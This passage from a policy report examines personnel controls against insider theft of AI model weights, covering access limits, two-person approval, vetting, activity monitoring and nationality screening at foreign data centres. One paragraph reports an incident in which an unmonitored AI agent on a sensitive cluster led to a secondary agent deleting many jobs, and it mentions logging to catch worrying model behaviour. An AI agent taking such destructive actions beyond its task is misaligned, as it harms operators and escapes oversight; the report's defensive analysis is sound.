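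Most developers will probably let some staff keep access to the weights. If the foreign sites are well protected, a recruiter seeking the weights may have more success approaching those employees, or the few people who can approve the release of a key.

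## What personnel controls protect against

Even with confidential computing, some people can still read the weights or release the keys. Personnel controls limit what each of them can do alone and help a company notice the few who might steal. Most of these controls would have hindered at least one of the twelve thefts compared earlier, but different controls would usually have hindered different thefts. All of them work less well at a site where the local government is behind the theft.

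### Fewer people with access

The simplest control is to remove access from people who don't need it. This should be easier for weights than for most industrial secrets. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to a full frontier model's weights. Researchers can run the model through tools without opening the weight file themselves.

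Anthropic announced plans for such tools in October 2024, according to its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary permission, for which an employee would need a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval.

Tighter access controls would probably have limited what German Aksenov took from ASML, but not what Wu and Ko showed their former TSMC colleague. They might also have helped Google, because thousands of employees could open the documents that Linwei Ding copied.

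Compartments go further by dividing a secret among the people who each need part of it. If every Samsung engineer had seen only a few steps of the memory-chip recipe, one person's notebook would have been much less useful. CXMT's Korean recruits had already tried to piece the recipe together from memory, with poor results. But engineers who can't see each other's work find it harder to solve problems that span compartments. *AI Security Priorities* warns that overly strict personnel security can slow research and make a company less attractive to talented people.

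A data centre can divide powers in the same way. It can let technicians open the server racks without giving them passwords for the machines, and give administrators the passwords without letting them into the hall. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for the most dangerous models, calls for keeping weights in isolated parts of the network where only tested and signed code may run, so a researcher could not simply type a command to copy them.

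### Two-person approval

Two-person approval requires two authorised people to consent to a sensitive action. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs.

The rule would have been impractical for most of the documents in the theft cases, because engineers open them all day. It might have stopped the two Micron engineers if Micron had applied it to bulk copying. The rule suits model weights much better, because few people have a reason to copy the whole file.

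Controls that require a second person can fail if that person is an accomplice or is not paying attention. Chen Li-ming found three TSMC employees willing to help him. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at Google, perhaps thinking it a harmless favour. At UMC, the executive who approved the off-network laptops wanted to hide Micron's files. An approver should therefore work in a different team from the person asking and not report to them.

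The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies the idea to buildings as well. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present. One of them must escort anyone else, including outside repair staff. This would address Shah and Feldman's concern about the maintenance contractor.

The two-person rule also takes a lot of trusted people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people in a hall around the clock takes at least nine staff working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Ten foreign sites would need at least 84, even if they could share staff perfectly. The rule makes theft harder for each of them but gives anyone trying to recruit an insider more people to approach.

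### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. He had a security clearance, so he had passed a much deeper check than a private company can normally carry out. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that people it trusted could be dangerous. It began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and used independent audits to find breaches of the rules.

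The NSA's response to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks is probably the best-known attempt to apply such controls across a large organisation, and the public results are mixed. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently locked the racks of servers holding secret data, meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access to its systems, or fully installed the software meant to monitor them. The leaks had embarrassed the agency, and it had had three years and ample legal powers to act.

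Leaks also continued. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another former NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. The next year Reality Winner, also a contractor, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news website. The agency's records showed that only six people had printed the report, and the FBI arrested her within days of the NSA learning of the leak. As with the printouts from SK Hynix's Shanghai office, investigators used the records to identify the person after the paper had left the building.

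These cases don't show that the changes failed, because nobody outside the agency knows how many leaks the changes prevented. An AI developer's task is easier in one respect, because hardly anybody needs to read a weights file, whereas the NSA has to let thousands of people read secret documents. But NSA employees are American citizens who accept intrusive checks as a condition of the job and face prison under secrecy laws if they leak. A developer renting a data hall in Abu Dhabi cannot count on any of these protections, which makes its task harder.

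### Vetting and re-vetting

Vetting means checking people before giving them access, and re-vetting means repeating the check later. Commercial checks usually cover only criminal records and past jobs. *AI Security Priorities* argues that these checks cannot identify contacts with foreign intelligence or financial trouble that leaves someone open to blackmail. A government clearance investigation covers both, as well as foreign travel and drug use, among other things. It can take months or years.

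The US government also checks its cleared staff continuously. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which proposes similar precautions for AI models themselves, adds that officials try to engage employees who seem to be heading towards a harmful act. This could help prevent theft, since the woman who printed SK Hynix's documents had reportedly just missed a promotion and Samsung's former manager Kim had lost his job.

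The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* tries to reproduce as much of this as a private company lawfully can. All staff would complete a long disclosure form modelled on the government's. At the two highest levels, investigators would also interview the employee and their references. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Employees in more sensitive jobs would have to report foreign contacts, outside work and travel. The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and accepts that developers may need the government's help.

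Vetting at hiring would have stopped few of the documented thefts. Jeon had joined Samsung as a school leaver, almost three decades before CXMT approached him. Re-vetting might have caught Ding, who was running a Chinese company while Google employed him, but only if someone had looked beyond what he disclosed. A travel rule might have led GE to question its engineer before he flew to Nanjing, though he knew GE would refuse permission and didn't ask. Ji Chaoqun, Xu's agent in Chicago, lied on his Army application and to the officer who interviewed him. Forms work best when people answer them honestly, although a false answer can help prosecutors later.

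*AI Security Priorities* reports that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A developer should therefore at least verify its remote administrators' identities in person.

Contractors are harder to vet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, says that about 50,000 vendor workers used Anthropic's models without filters for dangerous biological requests, and that only the vendors had vetted these workers. They had no access to weights, but the people who repair servers may be hired through a similar chain of companies. Even in the United States, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Stricter rules apply to federal systems in commercial clouds.

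Deep vetting also has limits. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) concludes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, because foreign agents are so hard to catch. It suggests that developers record every breach of security rules by staff and contractors, even if no one meant harm.

### Why screening mostly flags honest people

Few staff are secretly recruited by intelligence services, so most of the people a check flags can be innocent. Better investigators can only partly solve this problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, one of whom secretly works for an intelligence service. A check that catches 80 per cent of such recruits and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people.

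The check flags about 50 of the 999 honest employees and has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the recruit, so the expected total is about 51 people. The chance that a given flagged person is the recruit is about 1.6 per cent (0.8 divided by 50.75).

| Situation | Honest people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the recruit | Chance of missing the recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff, one check | About 50 | 1.6% | 20% |
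| The same staff, with a second check of everyone flagged | Two or three | 20% | 36% |
| 20 staff, one of them a recruit, one check | About one | 46% | 20% |

The second row assumes that the second check is as accurate as the first and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. The second check clears most of the honest employees the first one flagged, but it also gives the recruit another chance to pass. A company that dismissed everyone the first check flagged would lose about 50 honest employees and still have a one-in-five chance of keeping the recruit.

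The last row shows why checks are more useful in a small group that an intelligence service has targeted. But a company can't get this result just by shrinking the group. If it picked 20 of the 1,000 staff at random, there would be only a 2 per cent chance that the recruit was among them.

Repeating the checks creates more false alarms. A company that checks staff when they join and every 13 months afterwards would check each person five times in five years. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 23 per cent of honest staff would come under suspicion at least once. In practice the errors would probably not be independent. An employee with family abroad might trigger the same warning every time, so the same people would repeatedly come under suspicion.

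These percentages are invented, and no published study appears to give real ones for AI companies. The general result holds for any check that makes more than a few mistakes. A flag can justify a closer look or a temporary limit on access, but it is very weak evidence that someone is a spy.

### Watching what people do

Activity monitoring flags suspicious behaviour rather than suspicious people. The US government monitors users on all its classified networks. In the theft cases, monitoring revealed the printing in Shanghai and the phone-chip leak at Google, and it may have revealed the leak at TSMC. It did not detect Ding's first uploads for up to 19 months, and it had nothing to detect when an engineer copied Samsung's recipe by hand.

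Developers hope to use AI to read the logs that people don't have time for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a planned state of "eyes on everything", in which the company would log all its critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees or by the models themselves. The company has not yet reached this goal. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use was not logged set an AI agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic learned what had happened only after a secondary agent deleted a large number of jobs. Its after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters, and an insider planning a theft would look for gaps like these.

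Decoys produce fewer false alarms because few employees would have an innocent reason to open one. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights on its systems and watch for anyone who opened them. An insider who knew which file the servers really used could avoid the decoy. The same plans included sweeps for listening devices, which might find a recorder behind a television.

Some insider crimes follow nontechnical warning signs, such as long conflicts with colleagues or other signs of resentment at work, according to American government guidance reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The draft standard therefore calls for personnel, legal and security departments to share what they know. This could help a company support someone whose career has stalled, but it could also make staff afraid to complain. The guidance also warns about privacy.

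### When people leave

Seven of the twelve cases involved a job move, so a resignation is a reasonable time to look more closely at an employee. A company can end the person's access, collect its devices and search the records of what they copied. The search should cover the previous year or two, because Ding began copying long before he resigned. When Google searched his past activity, it found the early uploads within days, so a routine search on the day he resigned would probably have found them too.

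If Micron's records went back far enough, exit rules might also have exposed its two engineers, whose copied files were on a personal hard drive and a cloud account. Exit rules would do little about a recruited spy, who has good reason to stay in the job. Google's experience with Ding showed that signed promises are also weak protection.

An employer has less control over people after they leave. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes restricting what the few custodians of weights may do next. These restrictions may be hard to enforce in California, where agreements not to join a competitor are generally void. A company can still tell its current staff to report requests from former colleagues. Nothing in the public accounts of the TSMC case suggests that any of the three employees Chen persuaded had reported his requests.

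### Keeping investigations away from the site

Gu Gen, who managed IT security at Safran's Suzhou office, allegedly told an intelligence officer about the company's investigation. A developer can avoid such a leak by sending a foreign site's logs straight to a team in its home country and having that team investigate without telling local staff.

This would not have stopped the malware, because a different employee allegedly installed it. But it might have kept the investigation secret and the hackers' address in place for longer. SK Hynix's experience supports this, since its security staff in Korea could review the Shanghai office's printing records and nobody in Shanghai could hide the evidence.

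Local staff will still have to do some security work. A team in San Francisco can see that a server has gone offline, but someone in Abu Dhabi has to inspect the rack. The developer could send its own inspectors unannounced or ask two local companies to report separately. It should assume that anyone it asks for help may tell others about the investigation.

### What the laboratories promise

None of the leading developers appears to claim that its controls would stop a well-placed insider working for a state. Anthropic is the most explicit about this. Its February 2026 risk report describes protections against most criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders, but excludes "sophisticated insiders" and targeted state operations.

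The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. Anthropic applies it to any insider who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request an hour on such a system would count as sophisticated. The exclusion covers the people a recruiter would most want. Anthropic still applies controls to them, including a second employee's approval, but it doesn't promise that the controls will work.

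Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, and called the revision minor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no frontier developer could yet protect weights against such insiders or the strongest states. Anthropic expected this to get harder as it added computing power from providers with uneven security.

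It is unclear whether a cloud company's technician counts as an insider under Anthropic's policy. In the debate over *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, one participant argued that including everyone at a partner company whose systems process the weights, such as Amazon, would be a stretch. If that reading is right, the insider rules barely cover the people nearest to the machines at a rented foreign site.

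Google DeepMind raised its security standard for dangerous misuse in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new "Security Level 2+" takes RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on Google DeepMind's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

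OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it runs dedicated insider-risk programmes. It is unclear which kinds of insider the company expects them to stop.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry call for security at roughly RAND's SL4 for the most advanced future systems, though Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting them alone. A developer that spends heavily on insider controls loses some speed relative to competitors that don't, but someone recruiting insiders and looking for the easiest target will also notice which developers have weaker controls.

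### What changes abroad

A developer can ask its own government to help vet staff at home, but abroad the criminal record check may come from the host state. The government most able to recruit a technician would then also decide whether the technician's record looked clean. In the UAE, where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, an employer may also need records from India, Pakistan or the Philippines. American agencies may know little about any of these workers. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government must do to protect American-linked AI infrastructure abroad.

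Local law also limits how closely a company can watch its staff. OpenAI's Stargate programme includes Norway, which applies the European Union's data protection rules. Employers there need a legal basis for monitoring staff, must keep it proportionate, and may use criminal records only where the law allows. In Germany, if a works council represents the staff, it must agree before the company installs software that can monitor them. These laws make it much harder to investigate a technician's debts, relatives and private messages, but they don't rule out logging access to a weights file, which is easy to justify.

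Employment law can also limit who gets the jobs. Emirati law bans workplace discrimination by national origin, and both the UAE and Saudi Arabia require many private companies to employ a minimum share of their own citizens. The host government might not let a developer keep all locals away from its servers.

Pressure from the host state is the hardest problem, because most personnel controls depend on honest employees being able to refuse. A government can threaten a citizen's family or cancel a foreign worker's residence permit. Vetting can't detect disloyalty that begins only when officials make a demand. Monitoring might reveal a theft, but staff under orders could switch off the monitoring or explain the theft away.

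Two-person approval holds up best, provided the second person is outside the country. Officials in Abu Dhabi could compel a technician there but not an engineer in San Francisco. The developer would need to design its systems so that nobody at the site could bypass the remote approval, which again depends on the hardware. This would also give the technician some protection, because they could truthfully tell officials that no one in the building could copy the weights. Sending the developer's own staff to run the site would help less than it seems, because they would be subject to local law while they were there.

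### Screening by nationality

Some security specialists want developers to bar citizens of rival states, especially China, from the most sensitive work. They argue that an employee's loyalty is irrelevant, because China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens as well as companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Officials can also influence employees through relatives who still live there. Xu won over an engineer at Fokker by arranging help for the engineer's parents in China, and an officer could presumably withhold such help too. Supporters can also cite CSIS's conclusion that nationality helps predict who will spy, though its list of cases can't establish this.

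Critics point to the China Initiative, the Justice Department campaign that produced UMC's guilty plea, because several of its cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, and the department ended the campaign the following month. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas. Because these prosecutions concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than stolen secrets, they are poor evidence about who steals, but they do show how easily officials can mistake ordinary academic links for something worse.

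Excluding Chinese researchers would also deprive American companies of talent. By one measure that AI Frontiers cites, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, though many have since become citizens of other countries. Those turned away might well go to work for Chinese companies instead. The loss would be smaller if the rule covered only the few jobs with direct access to weights.

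The theft cases give some support to both sides. The engineer whom Xu approached at GE was born in China, Ding was a Chinese citizen, and Aksenov was a Russian who helped someone in Russia. But screening for ties to rival states would probably have missed the insiders in at least four of the twelve cases. Taiwanese engineers took Micron's files, and TSMC's secrets went to a Japanese supplier. Koreans have been accused or convicted in the Samsung recipe case and one of the two SK Hynix cases.

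Nationality is also an imprecise test. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees were Chinese citizens and its one recruit was certain to be among them. Each of the 300 would still have a 1 in 300 chance of being the recruit, compared with about 1 in 63 for someone flagged in the screening example. American law generally forbids employers to reject people for their national origin, with a narrow exception for jobs under government security programmes.

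It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to ask everyone in a sensitive job about specific ties: undeclared work for another company, contact with foreign officials, or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten. Those questions would cover both Ding's Chinese start-up and an American engineer's negotiations with a Gulf investment fund. They might still affect immigrants more, so a company would need to look at each case individually.

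In Abu Dhabi, the government with the most influence over the staff would be the UAE's, which is not on the usual list of rival states. Excluding every Chinese and Russian citizen from the site would do nothing about pressure from the UAE. A developer could hardly exclude Emiratis as well, because it would be calling their government a partner.
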